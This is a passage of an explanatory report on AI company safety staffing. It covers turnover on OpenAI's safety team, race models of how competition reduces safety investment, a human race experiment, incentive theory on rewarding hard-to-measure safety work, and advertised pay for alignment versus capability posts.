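The 14 departures Kokotajlo counted are two to four times the number expected at OpenAI. The gap could be smaller, because a fast-growing company has many new employees. If the people in SignalFire's data had joined only six months earlier on average, about 12 departures would be expected. Six months seems too short an average for hires spread over two years, but OpenAI certainly had many newcomers. Robinson was one of its longest-serving employees after three and a half years.

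The 14 decisions to leave also weren't independent of one another, even if nobody coordinated them. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who ran the Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. People often leave a job when their boss does, so a single dispute among OpenAI's leaders could account for many of the departures. That would make them weaker evidence of a general problem with safety work.

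Kokotajlo's count also has problems. He is a single source who was openly critical of OpenAI, and he had left in April, so he presumably learned of the later departures from other people. Still, Goldman names ten people who left, including Leike and Sutskever, so Kokotajlo probably didn't exaggerate the number very much.

The group of 30 is harder to check, because nobody has published a list of its members. OpenAI also had people working on the safety of its existing models, and some of them might count as AGI safety staff under a slightly wider definition. If the group had included 60 people, the same 14 departures would be 23 percent of it, close to the ordinary turnover in the last column of the table.

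Kokotajlo's count also leaves out later hiring. If OpenAI had replaced all 14 people by the end of the year, the group would have been as large as before, though less experienced. But OpenAI's figure in the 2025 count was 15, close to the 16 people who Kokotajlo said remained. The two counts may cover different kinds of work, but together they suggest that OpenAI had not rebuilt the group.

More people left OpenAI after Goldman's article. Miles Brundage resigned and the company disbanded his AGI readiness team. The Obsolete Newsletter took this as a further sign that OpenAI was moving away from its safety-focused mission. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record but gave no figures of its own.

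If the group stayed at half its former size, it was understaffed by the standard OpenAI had set at the start of 2024, when the company was willing to fund about 30 such jobs. OpenAI may have changed its mind for a good reason or moved the work to other teams, but it could have said so and given numbers.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Satisfied employees rarely announce publicly that they are staying. Suppose 20 people leave a safety staff of 200 in one year, and three of them publish letters saying that the company neglects safety. The other 17 may have left for higher pay, to move closer to family or because they shared the same worries, and nobody knows what most of the 180 who stayed think. The three letters are enough to show that a problem deserves investigation, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

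Some unhappy former employees also have financial reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI ended this practice after it became public. But former employees who own shares in an AI company still lose money if their criticism lowers its value.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. This makes his warning more credible, because he gave up money to make it. But he owned equity in OpenAI, so he still had some financial interest. Axios contrasts him with earlier critics who left after years of work, presumably with their shares. Someone who waits for shares to vest may publish a complaint long after the events that caused it.

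High pay can also keep people in jobs they dislike. Nolan reports that some top researchers at OpenAI earned more than $10 million a year. To stop employees from joining Sutskever's new company, SSI, OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity worth $20 million or more. If safety researchers get similar offers, a low departure rate might only mean that the company pays well.

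Turnover on safety teams is also hard to compare with ordinary turnover because of who joins them. People who think AI might kill everyone are especially likely to want to work on safety, and to quit if they conclude that their employer is making the danger worse.

Suppose 37.5 percent of these very worried people leave within eight months, compared with 12.5 percent of their colleagues. If 5 percent of the company is very worried, an average group of 30 employees will lose about four people in that time. If 80 percent of the safety team is very worried, a safety team of 30 will lose about ten. The company could treat safety researchers as well as its other employees and still lose them at more than twice the average rate.

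These departures could still be a warning about AI, since the worried people may be right. Comparing safety teams at different companies would give better evidence about staffing, because those teams attract similar people. If OpenAI's team lost 14 of 30 people while a team of the same size at Anthropic lost four, personality would be unlikely to explain the difference. SignalFire's rates don't allow this comparison because they cover all recent hires, not just safety staff.

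### Where the leavers went

When a safety researcher moves to another company's safety team, the first company loses a researcher but the field does not. Leike continued doing safety work at Anthropic, and Joe Benton does safety work at METR. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led alignment work there, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Lilian Weng, another former safety lead at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines.

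Sharma, a safety researcher, plans to leave the field to study poetry. Coxon said he was leaving the industry too, but he worked on capabilities, so counting all these resignations as losses to safety would overstate the damage.

According to SignalFire, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost eleven to one. Nolan thinks Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some of them, but its models were also popular with developers. The ratios don't distinguish safety researchers from anyone else. Safety researchers also move in the other direction, and Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI.

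Some moves do take working time away from the field. Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses to bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while still paying them. If a safety researcher spent a year idle under such a clause, the field would lose a year of their work, even though both companies wanted them to be working.

Where safety researchers work also matters to the public, even when their total number stays the same. In the earlier example, each new tester lowered the risk of an accident by less than the one before. If two companies each have ten such testers and five move from one to the other, the risk rises by about 0.65 percentage points at the company they leave. It falls by only about 0.39 points at the company they join, which already had people doing the most valuable tests. The combined risk therefore rises by about a quarter of a percentage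 point. At $5 billion per accident, the expected loss is about $13 million a year. It would be smaller if the new employer shared the testers' methods with the company they had left.

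## How competition between companies affects safety staffing

A tester who prevents a disaster at one AI company may also protect its competitors, which pay nothing for it. Each company therefore has a reason to hire fewer safety staff than would be best for all of them. Competition adds a second reason, because safety staff could instead help the company overtake its rivals.

### A simple model

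An invented model can separate the two reasons. Suppose *n* companies of equal size each put a share *s* of their staff on safety and the rest on capability work. The chance that no disaster strikes equals the average safety share of all the companies, and a disaster at any of them ruins them all. Without a disaster, a company earns an amount proportional to its capability staff. Company *i* can therefore expect

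(1 − *sᵢ*) × (average *s* of all companies).

If the companies chose one share together, each would get (1 − *s*) × *s*, which is highest at *s* = 1/2.

A company that decides alone faces a different calculation. Moving one percent of its staff to safety costs it one percent of its potential earnings, multiplied by the chance that no disaster strikes. But this raises the average safety share by only 1/*n* of a percentage point, because the other companies haven't changed anything. The company stops moving people when the cost equals the gain:

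average *s* = (1 − *sᵢ*) / *n*.

Since the companies are alike, they all end up with the same share, so *s* = (1 − *s*)/*n*, which gives *s* = 1/(*n* + 1). That is 1/3 with two companies and 1/6 with five.

All five companies would have higher payoffs if they all raised their safety share from 1/6 to 1/2, but none can gain by doing so alone. A company that did would lower its own payoff from 0.139 to 0.117 and raise each rival's to 0.194.

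So far the companies share a danger but don't compete for customers. To add competition, suppose customers prefer the more capable model, so each company's earnings also depend on how its capability staff compares with the average. The share of researchers in safety work that is best for the companies as a group is still 1/2, since they can't all be above average. But the share each company chooses for itself falls to 1/(2*n*).

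| Companies | Jointly best share | Own choice, shared danger only | Own choice, with a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 10% |

The share that is best for the companies jointly doesn't account for harm to the public. If a disaster also cost the public half as much as the companies could earn with all their researchers on capability work, the best share for society would be 75 percent.

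The assumption that matters most is that one company's neglect endangers all the others. If each company's risk of disaster depended only on its own safety share, and a disaster ruined only the company that caused it, each would choose a share of 1/2 however many rivals it had. The model also assumes that every safety worker is one fewer person on capability work, and that disaster is certain if nobody works on safety. If companies with no safety staff still had a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the jointly best share would fall to 37.5 percent. Two companies would then choose 17 percent each, and five would choose none. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how many people a real company needs, but the share falls as companies are added in both versions.

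The number of safety researchers can rise even as their share of staff falls. If companies face only the shared danger, two companies of 1,000 people each would have 667 safety staff in total, and five would have 833. But if the industry had a fixed pool of 3,000 people, splitting it among five companies instead of two would cut safety staff from 1,000 to 500.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. It assumes that only the first team to build a powerful AI matters. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's probability of success equals its precaution level, and failure causes a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of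 disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams are competing and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, and the gain is larger when μ, the importance of skill, is small. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when precautions equal μ/(*en*), where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If that number is above 1, teams take full precautions. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

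The formulas in the report give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, which means that capabilities can differ by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
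| Their own capability | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

Information about rivals' progress is dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind knows it could lose the race by slowing down. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A company can therefore employ more safety staff when its lead is longer. This suggests that the distance between the top two companies may matter more than the number of companies behind them.

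*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, a choice similar to a staffing decision. In the model, adding companies while the industry's total resources stay fixed shifts resources towards speed and raises the chance of doom if someone achieves AGI. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

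Racing towards something harmful can be rational for a company that can't escape the harm by staying out. Suppose a company would lose 100 in a disaster and gain 20 by winning the race, and four rivals already create a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the company stays out, it expects to lose 20. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 22 percent, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize if there is no disaster, so it expects to lose about 18.9. Joining is therefore better for the company, even though it puts everyone in more danger. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such companies "hope to be the one that wins".

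According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources may make AGI safer because companies can staff both capability and safety work. In a crowded market, a company would probably use much of any new staff budget to keep up with its competitors.

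### How much pressure the contest creates

A company may hurry because it wants profits sooner, because others bear part of the danger, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in a model of three companies. Each chooses how much of its compute to put into capability research, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three, and if they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

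Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts the delay. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, a 0.25 percent reduction is enough to justify waiting another month for profits. A company racing its competitors requires 8.3 percent. About 0.25 percentage points of that come from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and about 7.5 from the race.

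| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Contest, but each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger, but no contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The race lasts 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If companies first start counting all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because competing and ignoring danger multiply each other's effects: a company that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as tempted by any advantage over its rivals. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap.

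These results depend heavily on the assumed danger, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their compute into research. The contest must therefore make up whatever pressure impatience and shared danger don't provide, so its large share of the 8.3 percent mostly results from that choice. The model provides stronger evidence that the two forces reinforce each other than it does for the size of either force in real companies.

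Gan's main calculation fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute. When Gan raises this share to 25 percent at every company, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies respond to the lower risk by raising capability research to 75 percent of compute. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4 percent. The model probably exaggerates the companies' response, since it lets them spend all their compute on research and leave none for customers at no loss to themselves. But a company that hires more safety staff might still use some of the extra safety to release models sooner.

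One company acting alone reduces the risk of catastrophe fairly little. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

The Harris School of Public Policy reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, when one company credibly commits to safety, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up otherwise. The likely effect of one company expanding its safety staff therefore depends on how much the second-place company keeps.

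### When companies might pause unprompted

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace while continuing to compete. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. The companies in its model can watch each other and change speed at any time, unlike those in the simple model.

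In a model of two competing companies, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where the companies' top speed is 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

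A company that stays at the threshold gives up a fraction 1 − *g* of its top speed. If both companies stay there, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β) of growth, because its rival's slower progress does it less damage. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on where the danger of racing lies between these two amounts. The last column of the table uses invented values: α = 40 percent a year, β = 30 percent and *g* = 1/2.

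| Danger from racing | What companies do | Example, danger per year |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race | Below 5% |
| Between the two amounts | Race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 5% to 20% |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keep to the safe pace if they start level at the threshold | Above 20% |

The middle case fits executives who call for a slowdown but don't slow down. Both companies would earn more if both adopted the safe pace, but neither wants to adopt it alone. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead lets a racing rival catch up and then resumes racing. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

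Safety researchers could make restraint more likely by moving the threshold faster. If *g* rose from 1/2 to 3/4 in the example, the two amounts would fall to 2.5 and 10 percent. At a danger of 15 percent a year, two companies that could have gotten stuck in a race would then have no reason to keep racing. But safety advances on its own in this model, so the model can't explain how many safety researchers a company would hire. A company might well leave the expense to its rival, as in the simple model.

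Secrecy makes it harder for companies to hold back. If companies can see a rival's progress only when it releases a model, a longer delay before release lets a company that abandons the safe pace build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In most of the middle range, companies then keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back when the danger is great enough, but companies may not hold back if the winner takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyses two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The loser gets almost nothing, and waiting doesn't protect a player from a catastrophe that the other one causes. Each player therefore faces the same cost of catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so that cost doesn't deter either player from deploying, however large it is.

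Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. If a company's restraint would lead its rival to wait too, waiting does lower the danger, so the danger bears on the company's decision. The two papers differ mainly on whether a rival would respond to restraint and whether second place is worth having. On the second point, today's AI market looks closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh describe, since several companies sell frontier models at once, though that might change if one of them built AGI.

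### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete online for real money. They recruited 471 people through the research platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player ran an imaginary company for at least five rounds. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

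In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Winners who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

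The table shows the share of unsafe choices from the second round on. It also compares what each player could expect if both always played safe or both always played unsafe in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always play safe | Points each if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
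| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Players made unsafe choices more than half the time, even when a reckless winner could lose almost everything. In the 10 percent group, choosing unsafely was hardly a mistake, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title came from a later search for patterns in the data. When both players in a pair had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

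That result is fragile, because it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The opponent's last move was a better predictor of unsafe play. When a player had previously been safe and the race was roughly level, an unsafe move by the opponent went with about 80 percent higher odds of an unsafe reply. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this association may not be causal.

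Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. In the game, the risk fell only on the winner, whereas a company that neglects safety can also harm its competitors and the public. That wider harm is the main reason to expect a company to hire too few safety staff. The players also had two minutes per choice and a few pounds at stake, while an AI company has a board, lawyers, customers and months to decide.

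A game like this can offer control over the rules and a record of every move, which nobody has for a real AI company. The game makes it more plausible that managers would respond to a rival's shortcuts by taking their own, even if they don't enjoy taking risks. Some companies' safety rules already allow for this by making a promised pause depend on what competitors do. However, when Jacob Coxon resigned, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

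Using AI agents as players would make such games cheaper, but not necessarily more informative. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had several AI models play the same race, as well as versions with three to five players. Adding rivals had no consistent effect, and a model could recall the rules well but lose track of the score.

### When competition makes companies safer

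In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

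Polborn (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in another model, where the danger arises with two competitors but additional ones make everyone less reckless. A later paper by Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that more companies make the race riskier. These opposite results come from different assumptions, so the number of companies alone is a poor guide to how well they staff safety.

Sharing discoveries could also reduce competition. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Real companies would be tempted to publish late or keep their best ideas private, which would restore some of the competition. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

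Customers might reward safety directly. Suppose that, in the simple model, customers leave companies that have accidents, so each company's earnings also depend on its safety share compared with the average. Every company then assigns 50 percent of its researchers to safety, however many companies there are, because the average cancels out of the formula. If customers react twice as strongly, each company assigns 60 percent when there are two companies and 64 percent when there are five, so adding competitors increases safety staffing.

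Competition for customers rewards safety only if customers can tell which company was careless and can switch to another. That is realistic for everyday failures but not for severe risks, and after a large enough disaster switching would come too late. This competition may therefore increase a company's safeguards staff without giving it any reason to hire more alignment researchers.

Competition for researchers might help with that second group, since people who worry about severe risks can judge a company's alignment work better than most customers can. If 1,000 researchers would each take a 5 percent cut from a $1 million salary to work for a careful company (economists call this a compensating differential), the company would save $50 million a year, enough to employ 50 more safety researchers at $1 million each. Researchers could only exert this pressure if they had other employers to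 choose from, so a monopoly would risk less by neglecting safety.

Some of the engineers who left OpenAI for Anthropic may have preferred to work for a more careful company, but a company can attract such people just by seeming careful. If the researchers it attracts then work on capabilities, as Coxon did, it may also become a faster competitor.

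## How pay, promotion and measurement steer researchers

A company could resist pressure from its rivals and still get less safety work than its leaders want. Leaders set budgets and team sizes, but researchers choose how to spend much of their day, which projects to volunteer for and which job to apply for next. If capability work brings more money, faster promotion or better job offers, some will move towards it.

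### Rewarding work that is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding good work can make people neglect part of their job. In one of their examples, paying teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to work harder on the basic skills in the test, but also to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave classes the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

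AI companies have their own tests, called benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. A researcher who raises a model's score on a coding benchmark can point to the new score, but one who looks for signs of deception and finds none has less to show, because the model may be honest or the search may have been poor.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, applied here to AI, a researcher splits effort between capability and safety. The company can't see the effort. It sees only a noisy measure of each task, equal to the effort plus a random error, and pays a fixed salary plus a reward based on each measure. The researcher dislikes both hard work and unpredictable pay, and the company has to compensate for both. The best rewards are then

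b = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹ p.

- **b** is the pair of rewards, one for each extra unit of measured capability work and one for each extra unit of measured safety work.
- **p** is what an extra unit of effort on each task is worth to the company.
- **r** is how strongly the researcher dislikes risk.
- **C** is a 2 × 2 table (a matrix) of how tiring the work is. The numbers on its diagonal give how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the researcher does more of it. The other two give how much work on one task adds to the strain of the other.
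- **Σ** is a matrix of the random errors in the measures. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, and the other entries are zero if the errors are unrelated.
- **I** is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1, and the exponent −1 is the matrix version of division.

The formula follows from two steps. The researcher puts more effort into each task until the strain of a little more work equals the reward for it, so the efforts *t* satisfy C*t* = b. Knowing this, the company chooses the rewards that maximise the value of the work minus the strain and the cost of the risk.

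Suppose the company values both tasks equally, so p = (1, 1), and r is 1. C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so work on either task makes the other more tiring. The error variance is 0.5 for capability and 2 for safety. The formula then becomes two equations:

1.5 × (capability reward) + 1 × (safety reward) = 1

0.25 × (capability reward) + 3 × (safety reward) = 1

When the rewards are 0.47 for capability and 0.29 for safety, the researcher puts 0.43 units of effort into capability and 0.08 into safety. If the company could see effort, it would ask for 0.67 units of each.

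The researcher therefore spends about 15 percent of their effort on safety, even though the company values safety as highly as capability. Part of the gap arises because the measure of safety work is noisier. That alone would reduce safety's share of effort to a third if the two tasks didn't compete for the researcher's energy. The rest arises because the reward for capability work draws effort away from safety.

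The company might not want to pay for that much safety work. The formula gives the best rewards to offer if the company insists on some of each kind of work. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that insisting may not be worthwhile, because rewarding even a little work on a task exposes the researcher to a good deal of risk. The table compares the alternatives for the same example. The net gain is the value of the work minus the strain and the cost of risk, and all figures are averages per researcher.

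| Arrangement | Capability effort | Safety effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company can see effort | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rewards for both tasks | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Reward for capability only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Rewards for both, with safety as easy to measure as capability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Half the researchers do only capability work, half only safety | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

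With the original noise, the company does better by rewarding only capability, even though it then gets no safety work. Safety would have to be worth about 40 percent more than capability before the company did better by rewarding the same researcher for both. The company's leaders could sincerely say that safety matters as much as capability, and their pay system would still produce no safety work.

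### Weaker rewards or separate jobs

One remedy in the model is to weaken the reward for the easily measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary with no bonus is best if the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks are equally tiring. This assumes people will do some work without a bonus. Someone who is happy to work 40 hours a week for a salary will divide those hours as the manager asks. If the company adds even a small bonus for benchmark results, that person will spend all 40 hours on benchmarks.

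Fast-food restaurants fit this prediction. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that people who ran a franchise kept at least 90 percent of its sales, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically got no bonus for sales or profit. The chain avoids giving managers a reason to neglect the restaurant to raise this month's sales, because they would be damaging the chain's property, whereas franchise holders would be damaging their own. Safety work resembles restaurant maintenance because an AI company can skip it for a while without affecting this quarter's results.

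The other remedy is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and the tasks that are hard to measure in another, with weak rewards. In the example, specialists do twice as much safety work on average as researchers who do both, for about the same net gain. The company would still gain more from capability work alone, but only because the example values every hour of safety work equally. If the first few hours prevent the worst accidents, even a selfish company would want some safety specialists.

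This is a good argument for separate safety teams and against the integration that OpenAI's Mark Chen favours. A capability researcher who is supposed to spend a tenth of the week on safety is in the same position as the researcher in the example. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that companies can't always separate tasks. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, serves both capability and safety.

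The problem also shrinks if safety and capability work make each other easier. If the 0.5 in C were −0.5, the researcher would put 1.53 units of effort into capability and 1.18 into safety. An interpretability tool built for safety research might have this effect if it also helped the same person fix a failed training run. Safety work that only makes capability work more valuable to the company doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't make either task less tiring for the researcher.

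### Promotion and reputation

Raises, promotions and job offers depend on what managers and other employers can see of a researcher's work. Their effect is similar to paying researchers for higher benchmark scores, though AI companies probably don't do that directly. Economists call these incentives career concerns, and they can be strong even for someone on a fixed salary.

Prevented accidents are particularly hard to see. Suppose half of all testers are good and half are mediocre, and the yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent with a good tester and 2 percent with a mediocre one. After ten years without an accident, an outsider should raise the chance that the tester is good from 50 percent to only about 52.5 percent.

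Suppose that a good capability researcher improves a benchmark score in four years out of five, and a mediocre one in two out of five. After three successful years in a row, the chance that the researcher is good rises from 50 to 89 percent. A rival company can therefore recognise a good capability researcher long before it can recognise a good tester. The tester's manager knows more, having read the test reports, but has less reason to offer a raise if no rival is trying to hire the tester.

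Career concerns don't always favour capability work. Companies keep many of their training methods secret, so a rival may see that a model has improved without knowing who improved it, whereas a published paper on detecting deception has its authors' names on it. Alignment and interpretability researchers can build a reputation by publishing, while abuse analysts and people who test unreleased models mostly can't. Career concerns may therefore do more to draw people away from everyday safeguards work than from alignment research.

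### Pay for comparable jobs

Anthropic's job advertisements allow a rough comparison of pay. In March 2026, its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The closest match in capability work is a pretraining post, which Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) listed in April. Two further posts involve reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is for someone to make models better at programming. Its *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), updated in August 2026, is for someone to build the systems used for this training.

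| Anthropic post | Salary range | Midpoint | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | March 2026 |
| Pretraining | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 | April 2026 |
| Code RL | $500,000–$850,000 | $675,000 | August 2026 |
| RL engineering | $500,000–$850,000 | $675,000 | August 2026 |

The midpoint of the alignment salary range is 29 percent below that of pretraining and 37 percent below those of the two RL posts. The alignment and pretraining ranges start at the same salary, so a junior applicant might earn no more in pretraining, but the top of the pretraining range is 70 percent higher.

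Qualifications don't obviously explain the gap. For the RL engineering post, Anthropic asks for at least four years of software engineering and a wish to learn more about machine learning research. For the alignment post, it asks for significant engineering experience, some experience of AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research. By these requirements, the alignment researcher needs the stronger research background. But the company may have wanted more senior people for the capability jobs, or people who had run very large training systems, who are scarce.

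The advertised pay also changes a good deal. Anthropic offered $280,000 to $625,000 for the alignment job in early 2025 (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*) and a flat $350,000 in June 2026 (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, 2026). All these figures exclude equity, which could be worth more than the salary at a company growing this fast. The four advertisements suggest that an experienced researcher at Anthropic could earn considerably more in capability work, but they can't establish how the whole industry pays.

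Advertised salaries also leave out the offers companies make to the best-known researchers. Lazzaro (2024) writes in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that pay packages had reportedly reached $10 million by 2024, and that large companies such as Meta also attracted researchers with access to thousands of chips. Nolan reported that Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI for a team of about 60 before announcing Thinking Machines Lab.

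Neither Lazzaro nor Nolan mentions an offer of this size to a safety researcher, though some may have had one. Many safety researchers have the skills that capability teams want, so the bidding affects them too. An alignment researcher earning $425,000 who could get $600,000 in pretraining gives up $175,000 a year by staying. If the bidding for capability researchers doubles that gap, a company has to raise safety pay or expect more transfers, even if its researchers are as interested in safety as before.

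### What a sense of mission is worth

Some people will accept lower pay for safety work because they think it matters. The best-known study of such a compensating differential among researchers, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 2004), looked at postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. Firms that let scientists publish their research offered about 25 percent less on average.

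Stern found this trade-off between pay and publishing only by comparing job offers made to the same person. Suppose a brilliant biologist can earn $120,000 at a secretive firm or $90,000 at one that allows publishing, while a weaker biologist can earn $80,000 or $60,000. If the brilliant one chooses to publish and the weaker one doesn't, their salaries are $90,000 and $80,000. Publishing then seems to go with higher pay, although the brilliant biologist gave up a quarter of the $120,000 salary to publish.

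Anthropic's job advertisements have the same weakness, since different people apply for safety and capability jobs. The 29 percent gap is close to Stern's 25 percent, but it could come from a sense of mission, the scarcity of people who can train large models, or a difference in seniority. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on researchers who had offers for both kinds of job.

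Interesting work doesn't always lower pay. Stern distinguishes a preference effect, which lets firms pay less because scientists enjoy taking part in science, from a productivity effect. Williams (2015), in the MIT lecture slides *Scientific workforce*, explains that open science may also make a firm's research more productive, and that scientists may then share the gains. Safety researchers whose work helps sell a model could similarly earn more, while those who study severe risks would have to rely on their employer's goodwill.

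In *The Price of Silence*, Roach and Sauermann surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. The scientists varied considerably in how much pay they would trade for the freedom to publish, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay.

If AI researchers vary as much, a company can hire its first safety staff cheaply, but hiring many more will be expensive. People who care less about the mission will insist on more money, and the company may then have to give everyone else on the team the same raise, as with the eleventh tester in the earlier example. If it paid only the newcomers more, its most committed researchers would be its lowest paid.

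A sense of mission can also keep people at a careful employer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers move to Anthropic, as Jan Leike did. A company that lost its reputation for care might have to pay its safety staff the full market rate. For 100 researchers who had each accepted $175,000 a year less, that would cost $17.5 million a year. This is a weak deterrent to carelessness for Anthropic, which earns more than that from every three employees. Losing the researchers would probably hurt it more, and could leave it with people who are less likely to object to a hasty release.

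### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

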